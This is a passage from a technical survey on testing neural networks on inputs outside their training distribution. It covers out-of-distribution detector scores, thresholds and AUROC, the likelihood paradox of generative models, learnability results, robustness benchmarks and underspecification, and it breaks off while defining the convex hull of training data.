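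The requirement may also be weaker than correctness. For example, a proof that the classifier ranks "sandal" above "shirt" for anything it calls a sneaker doesn't show that those images are sneakers. *Generate and Verify* (2020) addresses this by including a meaningful physical quantity in the decoder's input, so the tool can compare the network's estimate with the quantity that produced the image. The paper describes its results as correct "modulo a generative model", meaning that they still depend on the decoder producing an accurate image of each scene. The method's main drawback is that verification tools scale poorly, which limits the size of both the network and the decoder.

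A tester can connect such a proof to a failure rate in use. Suppose a tool has proved that a network is correct on every image in a set *S*. The network can then fail only on images outside *S*, so

R(P) ≤ Pr( *x* is outside *S* | *x* drawn from *P* )

where *P* is the operational distribution. If *S* contains only the exact outputs of a VAE's decoder, almost every real photograph is outside it and the limit is close to 100%. The tool would have to prove the network correct on all images within some distance of a generated one, which is a much harder problem. The tester could then collect photographs from the vans and check how many are within that distance, without labelling them. If all of 10,000 independent photographs were, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 3 × 10^-4, provided that the correct answer for each photograph is the one the proof assumes for its part of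 *S*.

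## Rejecting outside inputs in operation

Once a network is in use, nobody controls which inputs reach it. A developer can add an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector that gives each input *x* a score *s*(*x*), which should be high for inputs like the training data and low for others. With a threshold *t*, the combined system has the structure that Dola and colleagues describe for ordinary code:

```
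if s(x) >= t:
    return N(x)
else:
    return abstain(x)
```

The square root routine can check exactly for negative inputs, but a check for inputs outside the training distribution is a statistical guess. The system will therefore reject some inputs that the network would have handled well and accept others unrelated to the network's task.

The developer must also decide what happens when the system abstains. A hospital can pass a rejected scan to a doctor. The sign reader in a delivery van can skip one photograph and wait for the next, but after several seconds without an answer, the van needs another source, such as a map or its driver.

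An inside input is one drawn from the training distribution, and an outside input is any other. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of outside input. Some still have a correct label, such as a typed digit given to a network trained on handwriting. Others belong to a class absent from the training data, such as a picture of an aeroplane given to a network that tells cats from dogs, so the network can't label them correctly.

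### Five common scores

Many detectors reuse the classifier they protect. For each class *k*, the classifier calculates a number *z*ₖ(*x*), called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities:

*p*ₖ(*x*) = e^(*z*ₖ(*x*)) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ(*x*))

The simplest score is the maximum class probability:

*s*(*x*) = maxₖ *p*ₖ(*x*)

It costs nothing extra to compute, and Li and colleagues describe it as still highly competitive on benchmarks.

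The energy score uses the logits before the conversion:

*s*(*x*) = log Σₖ e^(*z*ₖ(*x*))

The energy score is the negative of the energy. Converting logits to probabilities discards their overall size, while the energy score keeps it. In a two-class network, logits of 2 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 12 and 10 (0.88 and 0.12), but their energy scores are 2.1 and 12.1. This difference helps if familiar inputs tend to produce larger logits than unfamiliar ones.

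Another approach measures distance in feature space. Let *e*(*x*) be the list of numbers in the layer just before the logits. The developer calculates the average features μ_c of the training examples in each class *c*, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how the features vary around those averages. The Mahalanobis score is

*s*(*x*) = −min_c (*e*(*x*) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*e*(*x*) − μ_c)

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which the training features vary little. If the features are uncorrelated, a deviation of 0.3 adds 9 to the squared distance for a feature with a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 0.09 for one with a standard deviation of 1.

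The remaining two scores need a separate model of the data. One is the log-likelihood log *p*(*x*) under a generative model. The other is the negative reconstruction error, −‖*x* − *x̂*‖², where *x̂* is a VAE's reconstruction of *x*, as in SelfOracle.

### Setting the threshold

A developer can set the threshold using only inside inputs. To reject 5% of them, the developer scores 10,000 examples that neither the network nor the detector trained on, sorts the scores and puts *t* just above the 500th lowest. Training examples are unsuitable because networks tend to be more confident on them. With 10,000 examples, the actual false-alarm rate should be within about 0.4 percentage points of 5%, whereas with 100 it could easily be 2% or 9%.

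Like SelfOracle's threshold, this sets the share of inside inputs that the detector wrongly rejects, but not the share of outside inputs it catches.

Researchers often compare detectors without choosing a threshold. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a random inside input *x* scores higher than a random outside input *x*′, with ties counted as half:

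AUROC = Pr( *s*(*x*) > *s*(*x*′) ) + ½ Pr( *s*(*x*) = *s*(*x*′) )

A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many outside inputs at a practical threshold. If inside and outside scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 catches only about 57% of outside inputs at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Catching 95% at that rate requires an AUROC of about 0.99.

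Another common measure is FPR@95, the share of outside inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of inside inputs. Someone might use that threshold in practice, so FPR@95 is easier to turn into a failure rate.

### The arithmetic for 10,000 inputs

Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are outside the training distribution. The detector rejects 95% of the outside inputs and 5% of the inside ones. The network is wrong on 1% of inside inputs and 90% of outside ones, counting any answer as wrong if the input has no correct label.

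| | Inputs | Rejected | Accepted | Wrong answers without the detector | Wrong answers with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | 9,900 | 495 | 9,405 | 99 | 94 |
| Outside | 100 | 95 | 5 | 90 | 4.5 |
| Total | 10,000 | 590 | 9,410 | 189 | 98.5 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, are right, because inside inputs outnumber outside ones by 99 to 1. In general, if π is the share of outside inputs, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

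π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

With the same detector, 68% of alarms are right if 10% of inputs are outside the training distribution, and 2% are right if 0.1% of inputs are. If 1% of inputs are outside, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to just under 1%, without losing any detections, for half the alarms to be right.

The failure rate falls from 1.89% (189 in 10,000 inputs) to 1.05% (about 98.5 in 9,410 accepted inputs). Nearly all the remaining failures are on inside inputs, so a better detector of outside inputs could hardly improve the result.

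The system abstained 590 times to avoid about 90 wrong answers. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is more than about 6.5 times as bad as an abstention. At this rate, the van camera, which takes ten images a second, would produce about 2,100 abstentions an hour, far too many for a person to handle.

The calculation assumes that the network's errors are independent of the detector's decisions among inside inputs and, separately, among outside inputs. The 495 wrongly rejected inputs would then include about five of the 99 inside errors, their proportional share. This assumption is often too pessimistic, because a detector that uses the maximum class probability rejects inputs on which the network is unsure, and the network is more likely to be wrong on those. If the 495 included 40 of the inside errors, the failure rate on accepted inputs would be about 0.67%. In the worst case, the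 495 include no inside errors and the network fails on all five missed outside inputs, which gives a failure rate of 104 in 9,410, or 1.11%.

### Generative models that prefer other datasets

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that the likelihood score can fail completely as a measure of whether an input resembles the training data, even though it seems to be the most direct one. They trained Glow, a flow model, on CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles and measured the likelihood of other images. They reported the results in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

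| Training data | Test images from the same dataset | Images from another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN house numbers) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the difference of 1.075 bits per value is about 3,300 bits per image. Averaged on a log scale, the density Glow assigned to house numbers was about 10^994 times the density it assigned to images from its own CIFAR-10 test set. A detector that rejected images with low likelihoods would accept the house numbers more readily than the CIFAR-10 images.

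The whole distribution of scores had shifted, so a few odd images didn't cause the difference. The result also held at every stage of training. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern in VAEs and PixelCNN, and in Glow models trained on celebrity portraits or ImageNet. The reverse did not hold, since Glow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood.

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this partly to the two datasets' different variances. For example, suppose the model is a standard bell curve in each of 3,072 dimensions and fits its training data perfectly, while the outside data has the same mean but half the standard deviation. The outside points lie nearer the peak, so their average log-density is higher by 0.375 in each dimension, or 1,152 in total. This corresponds to a density about 10^500 times as high.

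*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) suggests checking whether an input is typical instead of whether its density is high. Random draws from a high-dimensional bell curve, like the codes of a VAE, lie in a thin shell away from the peak. In the example, training points are about 55 units from the centre and outside points about 28, so rejecting densities that are too high or too low would separate them. The paper reports that success on real images varied drastically between generative models, even for the same pair of datasets.

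Other researchers put more of the blame on the models. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the failures to models that misestimate the training distribution. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows learn how nearby pixels relate to each other rather than what an image shows. A picture of something absent from the training data can therefore get a high likelihood if its nearby pixels are easy to predict from one another.

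These models never generate house numbers, even though they give them high density. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) propose that this happens because probability is density multiplied by volume, and the volume around simple images can be tiny. In their three-dimensional example, the inside data forms a flat disc and the outside data a thin needle. Suppose both have a thickness of 10^-6 and extend about one unit in their long directions, and the model gives the needle a total probability of one in 10,000. The density at the needle's centre is still about 100 times that at the disc's centre, because the needle is thin in two directions and the disc in only one.

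Kamkari and colleagues turn this into a detector that accepts an input only if its likelihood is high and the model's distribution around it extends in many directions. They estimate the number of directions, called the local intrinsic dimension, from the trained generative model. The detector matched or beat the best earlier methods that used the same kinds of generative model.

A better generative model wouldn't solve every problem with likelihoods. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that densities depend on how the data are encoded. Suppose a pixel's brightness *x* is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If a camera records *y* = *x*² instead, the density becomes 1/(2√*y*), which is highest for dark pixels. A detector that rejects low densities would then reject bright pixels first, although the scenes and their probabilities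 are unchanged.

Li and colleagues add that the useful quantity is the ratio *p*(*x* | outside)/*p*(*x* | inside). By Bayes' rule, the odds that *x* is outside are proportional to this ratio, which doesn't depend on the encoding. A model of the inside data provides only the denominator. In their one-dimensional example, the inside and outside data follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the inside data rejects points far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of about 0.86. Rejecting the largest values gives 0.92, the best possible, but the developer would have to know that outside values tend to be larger.

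### What a detector can learn from inside data alone

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) examined when any method could solve the problem, even with unlimited inside data. They call detection learnable for a collection of pairs of inside and outside distributions if a single algorithm, trained only on inside examples, approaches the lowest achievable error for every pair as the number of examples grows.

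Detection provably isn't learnable if the collection contains all possible pairs of inside and outside distributions. The reason is easiest to see when the two distributions are the same. Let α be the share of inputs in operation that come from the outside distribution. A detector that accepts everything has an error rate of α, and one that rejects everything has an error rate of 1 − α. The best choice depends on whether α is above or below one half, but the training examples contain no information about α. Partial overlap causes the same difficulty on the inputs that both distributions can produce.

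Detection can be unlearnable even if the two distributions never overlap. Any finite set of inside examples leaves gaps, which could contain either new inside inputs or outside ones. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is unlearnable in this case for any set of detectors with limited flexibility, measured by the VC dimension, if they can accept infinitely many inputs. For detectors built from fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images satisfy this condition, but MNIST's format allows 256^784 possible images, far too many for the condition to help much in practice.

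A longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar limits even for AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also prove that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which outside distributions matter.

These theorems cover the worst pair of distributions in a collection, and real data may be much easier. Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable for images when the outside images clearly differ from the training images in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

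Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, give a more optimistic analysis. If every outside input is more than a distance τ from every possible inside input, a detector that accepts only the inputs within τ of a training example never accepts an outside input. It also wrongly rejects fewer and fewer inside inputs as the training set grows.

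If the inside data also lies within a region of known size, Garov and Chaudhuri can state in advance how many examples are enough. Without that limit, the method still works eventually, but no single number of examples is enough for every distribution. They also prove that separation without a minimum distance isn't enough, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Their positive result needs a distance measure under which the gap exists. The gap may not exist when distance is measured between raw pixels, since a small change can close the loop of a 5. Filling a 784-dimensional space with examples can also take an enormous number of them.

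Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real datasets and benchmarks have helpful properties of this kind. This is plausible, but a developer then needs evidence that the outside inputs in operation also have those properties.

### Detectors that reuse a classifier

Li and colleagues argue that the detectors developers use most do not directly measure whether an input comes from another distribution. A feature-based detector measures whether an input has unusual features, and a logit-based one measures whether the classifier is uncertain about the label. The classifier learns only what it needs to separate its own classes. One trained on cars and trucks may confidently label a dog as a truck, because separating cars from trucks does not require features that distinguish dogs from vehicles.

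In one experiment, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks was 95% accurate on those classes. The features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537 for detecting the dogs, barely better than chance.

Li and colleagues then tested the scores at a larger scale, with classifiers trained on ImageNet. Outside data is called "near" if it resembles the inside data and "far" if it is clearly different. Their near data was ImageNet-OOD, which contains classes absent from ImageNet. Their other outside data included Textures, which contains close-up patterns, and iNaturalist, which contains photographs of species.

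| Inside data | Outside data | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs with several possible labels | ImageNet-OOD | Logit-based | AUROC about 0.6 |
| ImageNet | Striped patterns from Textures | Logit-based | About the same as chance |
| ImageNet, average over 14 models and several outside datasets | Several | Logit-based | Accepts over 60% of outside inputs |
| Multi-NLI sentence pairs | SNLI sentence pairs | Uncertainty-based | Accepts over 95% |
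| Multi-NLI sentence pairs | QNLI sentence pairs | Uncertainty-based | Accepts over 92% |

The last three rows use thresholds that accept 95% of inside inputs. Inputs far from the training data weren't always easy to detect, as the striped patterns show. In the example of 10,000 inputs, if a detector accepts 60 of the 100 outside inputs and still rejects 495 inside ones, only 7% of the inputs it rejects are outside inputs. The failure rate on accepted inputs then falls from 1.89% to 1.56%, instead of to 1.05%.

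For BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the results are hardly better than rejecting 5% of inputs at random, which would accept 95% of the outside ones. But SNLI uses the same task as Multi-NLI with sentences from a different source, so accepting SNLI inputs does no harm if BART labels them correctly. Li and colleagues similarly note that developers often want a network to handle noisy images or scans from a new hospital instead of rejecting them.

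Logit-based scores can flag photographs that have several possible labels. These count as false alarms when the aim is to find outside inputs, but abstaining on them may be sensible when the aim is to avoid wrong answers. A developer who mainly wants a lower failure rate may therefore get more from a logit-based score than its AUROC suggests, although the score won't help with outside inputs that the classifier labels confidently.

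### Attempts to improve these detectors

Feature-based scores suffer because classifiers have hundreds of features and only some help to detect a given kind of outside input. More careful engineering could partly solve this problem. Li and colleagues used the outside data itself to select the most useful combinations of features, which raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best combinations for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on other outside datasets, so a developer who doesn't know what the outside inputs will be can't make the right selection.

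Larger models trained on more data do better, and Li and colleagues recommend this kind of training for anyone who relies on a supervised detector. To test how much information the features contain, they also trained a linear classifier on features from both inside and outside images. Even with DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large image model trained on internet-scale data, this classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 0.95, where 1 is perfect. They call the shortfall irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a more flexible classifier might use the same features better. A real detector has no outside examples to learn from, and the best one they tested did considerably worse.

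Another method, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to give every class the same probability on some outside images. This improved detection on most of the datasets with new classes, though not on MNIST, whose images look quite unlike the training photographs. It also lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on altered images that still had a correct label.

A developer could instead add an "anything else" class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. This approach suits a system whose outside inputs are predictable, because the developer can collect similar examples for training.

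Ensemble methods train several networks and treat disagreement among them as a sign of an outside input. The networks disagree partly because there is too little data to determine the right parameters, so disagreement tends to shrink as the training set grows. In an experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, Li and colleagues used a related method that estimates uncertainty about a network's final layer. It got worse at detecting outside inputs as they added inside data. Combining feature-based and logit-based scores helped on some datasets and models but not consistently.

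### Scoring the input and the prediction together

For scientific models, the most useful warning is often that a prediction is likely to be inaccurate, whether or not its input is unusual. Raonic, Mishra and Lanthaler (2026), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, a paper at the ICLR machine learning conference, propose a score for this. It applies to networks that predict quantities, such as the flow of a fluid, which have no class probabilities. The method works as follows:

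1. They train the prediction network *N* as usual, and separately train a diffusion model on pairs of inputs and correct outputs.
2. For a new input *x*, they calculate the prediction *N*(*x*).
3. They use the diffusion model to estimate the log-likelihood of the pair (*x*, *N*(*x*)).
4. They accept the prediction if this score is above a threshold.

The score has two parts:

log *p*(*x*, *N*(*x*)) = log *p*(*x*) + log *p*(*N*(*x*) | *x*)

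The first part is low for unusual inputs, and the second is low if the prediction doesn't look like a correct output for that input. Raonic and colleagues also derive an approximate link between low joint likelihood and large error, but they call the derivation heuristic, so a high score doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction.

They set the threshold at 1.5 standard deviations below the median score, using 32 samples from the training distribution and no outside data. If the scores followed a bell curve, this would reject about 7% of inside inputs. With only four samples, the threshold was unreliable and rejected many more test inputs.

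The table compares the joint likelihood with the best of four other scores, which Raonic and colleagues adapted to use the same diffusion model. The AUROC here measures how well a score separates predictions with large errors from those with small ones. An error counts as large if it exceeds 95% of the errors on the samples used to set the threshold.

| Task | Joint likelihood, AUROC | Best other score, AUROC | Joint likelihood, correct decisions |
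|---|---|---|---|
| Wave equation | 0.936 | 0.946 | 85.5% |
| Fluid flow, one family of training flows | 0.999 | 0.999 | 99.4% |
| Fluid flow, a mixture of training flows | 0.992 | 0.918 | 94.7% |
| Humidity forecast | 0.992 | 0.998 | 95.6% |
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.808 | 0.808 | 74.3% |

The joint likelihood had the highest average AUROC, at 0.945, but almost all of its lead comes from the mixture of flows. The evidence is clearer that a score should include the prediction. On the mixture, the likelihood of the input alone showed no clear relation to the error. One family of flows had the highest input likelihoods but also large errors, because its flows were hard to predict.

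The humidity experiment is closest to ordinary use. Raonic and colleagues trained a network on satellite-based data for South America from 2016 to 2021 and tested it on data from 2023. The detector accepted most forecasts for South America and rejected most for Australia and Oceania and all for Africa and Asia, where the forecasts were poor. Computing the score took a fraction of a second.

The tumour results are much weaker, with about one decision in four wrong. A joint likelihood is still a density, so Le Lan and Dinh's objection about encoding also applies to it. The method needs enough pairs of inputs and correct outputs to train a good diffusion model, and in the wave experiment the score tracked the error closely only after long training.

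Raonic and colleagues also fit a curve that converts the score into an estimated error. To do this, the developer needs correct outputs for about 64 inputs from the new conditions. A forecaster could then give each prediction a rough error estimate instead of only accepting or rejecting it.

### Testing a detector without tuning it to the test

Choosing a detector's settings with the same outside data used to test it can easily make the detector look good. Dola and colleagues chose DAIV's threshold by how well it separated digits from clothing, which partly explains its high score on that task. Li and colleagues' feature selection experiment shows how large this effect can be, because settings that suited one outside dataset did worse on the others.

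A developer can avoid this by fixing the network, the score and the threshold before looking at the outside test data. Held-out inside inputs are enough to set the threshold. If the developer needs outside examples to choose between scores or to train the detector, the test should use different kinds of outside examples. For the sign reader, the developer might use photographs of fog and advertising boards for development, then test on snow, damaged signs and a foreign country's signs. Different photographs of the same fog would not be a fair test. With a large pretrained model, the developer should also consider whether its training data included pictures similar to those in the test.

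The developer should report results separately for each kind of outside input and include outside inputs close to the training distribution, which are usually more realistic than pictures from an unrelated dataset. If the detector catches all 300 independent photographs of damaged signs, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about 1% on its miss rate for similar damaged signs, but no bound for other kinds of input.

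The developer should then run the network and the detector together on a sample from the operational distribution. People label the accepted inputs, and the share of wrong answers among them estimates the failure rate without assuming that the detector's decisions are independent of the network's errors. They should also label the rejected inputs to find out how many correct answers the detector rejected. The developer can repeat the calculation at several thresholds, using data reserved for choosing the threshold, to see how the failure rate changes with the share of inputs accepted.

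Such a sample gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate when outside inputs are rare. If 10,000 inputs include 100 outside ones and the detector catches 95 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 89% to 98%. The 100 may also include few of the most dangerous kinds, so the developer needs separate tests with many examples of each kind.

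## Which inputs outside the training distribution still need tests

Rejecting an unfamiliar input only helps if the system can do something safe instead. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) gives the example of a car without a steering wheel, which can't hand control to a sleeping passenger. Its developer needs to know how well the network works in fog, even if the training data contains no fog.

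Tests drawn from a model of the training data can't show which inputs outside the training distribution still need tests. *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (2022) acknowledges that such methods assume the inputs in use have the same distribution as the training data. That assumption stops being true when a company moves its vans to another country, a lens gets scratched or a hospital starts treating a different population.

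In March 2026, the US road safety regulator NHTSA upgraded its investigation of how Tesla's driving software performs in poor visibility, which covers about 3.2 million cars. The investigation concerns nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which sun glare, fog or airborne dust degraded the cameras' view, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026). NHTSA found that the software had failed to detect these common conditions and had not given drivers enough time to react, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026). Tesla says it has since updated its cameras and software. The crashes are a good reason to test driving software in these conditions, although they don't establish a failure rate or show whether Tesla's training data lacked such conditions.

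Attackers are a separate problem because they choose inputs without regard to probability. Suppose the sign reader fails on one in a million of the photographs its vans take. An attacker who can find and reproduce one of those failures will succeed every time, so a low failure rate gives no protection. Lohn treats attacks as a special case of outside inputs and notes that snow, unlike an attacker, won't change the way it falls to defeat a network. Defences can be legal as well as technical. Anyone who knows cars can drain the brake fluid from one, and society relies partly on the law to prevent it.

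### The argument against average error

Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, argue that average error on a reference distribution is the wrong target, even if that distribution matches actual use. A network with 99% accuracy may have severe faults within the other 1%. They object to three kinds of equal weighting:

- **Examples:** if few test images contain people, errors on those images hardly affect the score.
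- **Contexts:** a missed stop sign counts the same whether or not a pedestrian is nearby.
- **Errors:** mistaking a person for an animal counts the same as mistaking a cat for a dog.

They recommend designing test cases for rare situations, ranking failures by severity, comparing results across groups of people, and testing the network together with the rest of the system.

One reply is that an average can include severity. If *c*(*x*) is the harm from a wrong output on input *x*, the tester can estimate the expected harm E[*c*(*x*)ℓ(*x*)] instead of the failure rate. Suppose the sign reader makes ordinary errors on 1% of photographs, each with a harm of 1. Suppose also that one photograph in 100,000 shows a temporary stop sign at an accident, and that the network misreads half of these, each with a harm of 10,000. Ordinary errors then add 0.01 per photograph to the expected harm, and misread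 temporary signs add 0.05.

A random sample of 10,000 photographs has only about a 10% chance of including a temporary stop sign. Sampling from the operational distribution is therefore a poor way to choose tests. The tester has to collect photographs of these signs deliberately, then use the operational distribution to reweight the results. Even when nobody can estimate the weights, the tests can still find faults.

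### Lohn's 2020 study

Lohn questioned the common description of neural networks as brittle, arguing that it was not clear that they work well within certain limits or that they break outside them.

Within the training distribution, networks were far less reliable than safety engineers usually require. Lohn translated the safety integrity levels in industry standards into approximate failure rates. The general standard IEC 61508 has four levels for systems that operate only occasionally, from about 10^-1 failures per use at the lowest to 10^-4 at the highest. The best ImageNet classifiers of 2020 misclassified more than one image in 100, so they reached the lowest level at best. A classifier running continuously at ten images a second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to meet even aviation's lowest numerical level, 10^-3 failures per hour. Both comparisons assume that every misclassified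 image causes a system failure.

Accuracy mostly fell gradually outside the training distribution. Lohn altered 1,000 ImageNet images in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening and covered patches, at ten strengths each, and ran five standard classifiers on them. As Gaussian blur increased, accuracy fell roughly linearly, then levelled off well above chance. Many small covered patches lowered accuracy more than one large patch with the same total area.

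These curves are averages over 1,000 images. The network could fail abruptly on each image, and the average would still fall smoothly if those failures happened at different amounts of change. A smooth curve therefore doesn't show that a small change to a particular photograph is harmless.

Lohn also cites results for Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser that got 5.2% of words wrong on clear recordings of people reading aloud, compared with 5.8% for human listeners. On real noisy recordings, the system got 21.6% wrong and humans 11.8%. Lohn calls the decline comparable to that of humans, which seems generous because the system made nearly twice as many errors as they did on the noisy recordings.

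Lohn proposed separate reliability targets for inputs at different distances from the training distribution, from "near" to "very far". A certifier would set each target according to how often inputs at that distance were likely to occur. This is sensible if distance predicts how difficult the inputs are, but later results cast doubt on whether it does.

### Results for recent models

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested models that answer questions about images, using 49 kinds of alteration at up to three strengths each. On unaltered images, nine open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters correctly answered 85% to 91% of the questions in MMBench, a multiple-choice test. Strong darkening lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on average, while mild "glass blur", which displaces nearby pixels, lowered it by 8.1. Glass blur did less harm at higher strengths. For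 most models, more than 70% of the mild alterations lowered accuracy by no more than one point, but the most harmful alteration across all strengths lowered each model's accuracy by 26 to 34 points.

Some of these drops in score may not reflect mistakes by the models. Turning an image upside down lowered the score by 10.3 points and inverting its colours lowered it by 10.1, but Saxena and colleagues still counted the original answers as correct. If a question asks which object is at the top, or what colour a car is, the correct answer may change with the image. This doesn't explain the result for glass blur, which leaves the objects and their colours in place. The strongest current models may also do better than these fairly small ones.

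Other recent results show that severity does not reliably predict accuracy. In *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026), a multimodal model's accuracy on questions about damaged images stayed between 55% and 61% across five kinds of damage at three strengths. Accuracy was higher with severe overexposure (60.5%) than with mild (56.8%). *BRUCE* (2026) found that robustness on science questions varied between datasets and that a smaller model could be more robust than one with 72 billion parameters.

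Performance declines steeply on some tasks. *SSA* (2025) trained small transformers to infer linear functions from examples, and their squared error rose sharply when the test functions were more widely spread than the training functions. This decline looks steeper than a decline in accuracy partly because squared error has no upper limit, while accuracy can't fall below zero.

Testers need data from outside the training distribution to find out how far a network's accuracy falls there, even when scores on the training distribution rank networks correctly. In a pattern called "accuracy on the line", networks that score higher on the training distribution also score higher outside it. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) considers this pattern useful for choosing between models but notes that some benchmarks don't follow it. In its experiments, the relation between a text's source and its label changed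 after training, and accuracy on the worst-served group in the original data did not predict accuracy on the worst-served group after the change. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark in which robustness and accuracy were only weakly correlated.

That fall is hard to estimate without labels. According to *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), existing methods rely on the tested model's own outputs, such as its confidence, which become less reliable as the inputs change. The paper proposes also using a second, more general model.

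A tester also has to know which inputs are outside the training distribution. Drawings were outside it for early classifiers trained mainly on photographs, but models trained on web images have encountered many drawings. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) trained CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on 57 million images filtered to leave only photographs. This model correctly classified 17.8% of drawings and other artistic renditions, compared with 39.6% for a version trained on the same number of unfiltered web images. The two versions did about equally well on photographs. A good score on drawings may therefore come from drawings in the training data, so it is weak evidence of how the model will handle kinds of input it was not trained on.

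### Equal scores and different networks

Two networks can have the same accuracy on held-out data and behave differently on other inputs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many such networks. Arbitrary details, such as the random initial parameters, then determine which one the developer gets.

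One example is a model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the transmission rate and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.3 per day if β = 0.5 and *D* = 5, and also if β = 0.4 and *D* = 10. Both versions fit the early data equally well, so collecting more of it would not help determine which is right. But at the peak of the epidemic, about 23% of the population is infected at once in the first version and 40% in the second.

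For images, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, that differed only in their random seed. They also trained 30 copies of a larger classifier that shared an initial stage of training on about 300 million images. The table gives the average accuracy on each test and, in brackets, the standard deviation between copies in percentage points. ObjectNet contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

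| Test images | ResNet-50 | Larger classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Strongly pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Strongly altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Strong motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If the scores on pixelated images followed a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 copies would typically differ by about 11 points. A copy's score on ordinary images was a poor predictor of how well it would do on pixelated ones. More training data greatly improved accuracy on the altered images, but the copies still differed.

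Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease also varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set. For skin conditions, accuracy varied between networks on some skin types, but much of that variation could have been due to chance. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports that language models fine-tuned with different random seeds can also match in accuracy while disagreeing on individual examples.

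Underspecification differs from a misleading pattern in the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors drew around suspicious spots. Retraining wouldn't remove that fault, because the marks did help on the training distribution. When the problem is underspecification, a developer can train several networks and keep one that does well on the additional tests, without necessarily losing accuracy on the training distribution. The developer should then confirm the result on new examples.

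D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of "stress test", which a developer could apply to the sign reader. A stratified test compares accuracy across groups, such as clean and rusty signs. A shifted test measures accuracy on a changed distribution, such as photographs from a new camera. A contrastive test changes one thing in an input, such as the colour of a car behind the sign, and checks that the output stays the same. The developer has to repeat these tests after retraining, even if the data and code are unchanged.

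### What "inside" means in many dimensions

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that nearly every new input is outside the training data in a geometric sense. The convex hull of the training examples *x*₁, ..., *x*_N is the set of all their weighted averages:

*x* = Σ *w*ᵢ *x*ᵢ, where every *w*ᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ *w*ᵢ = 1

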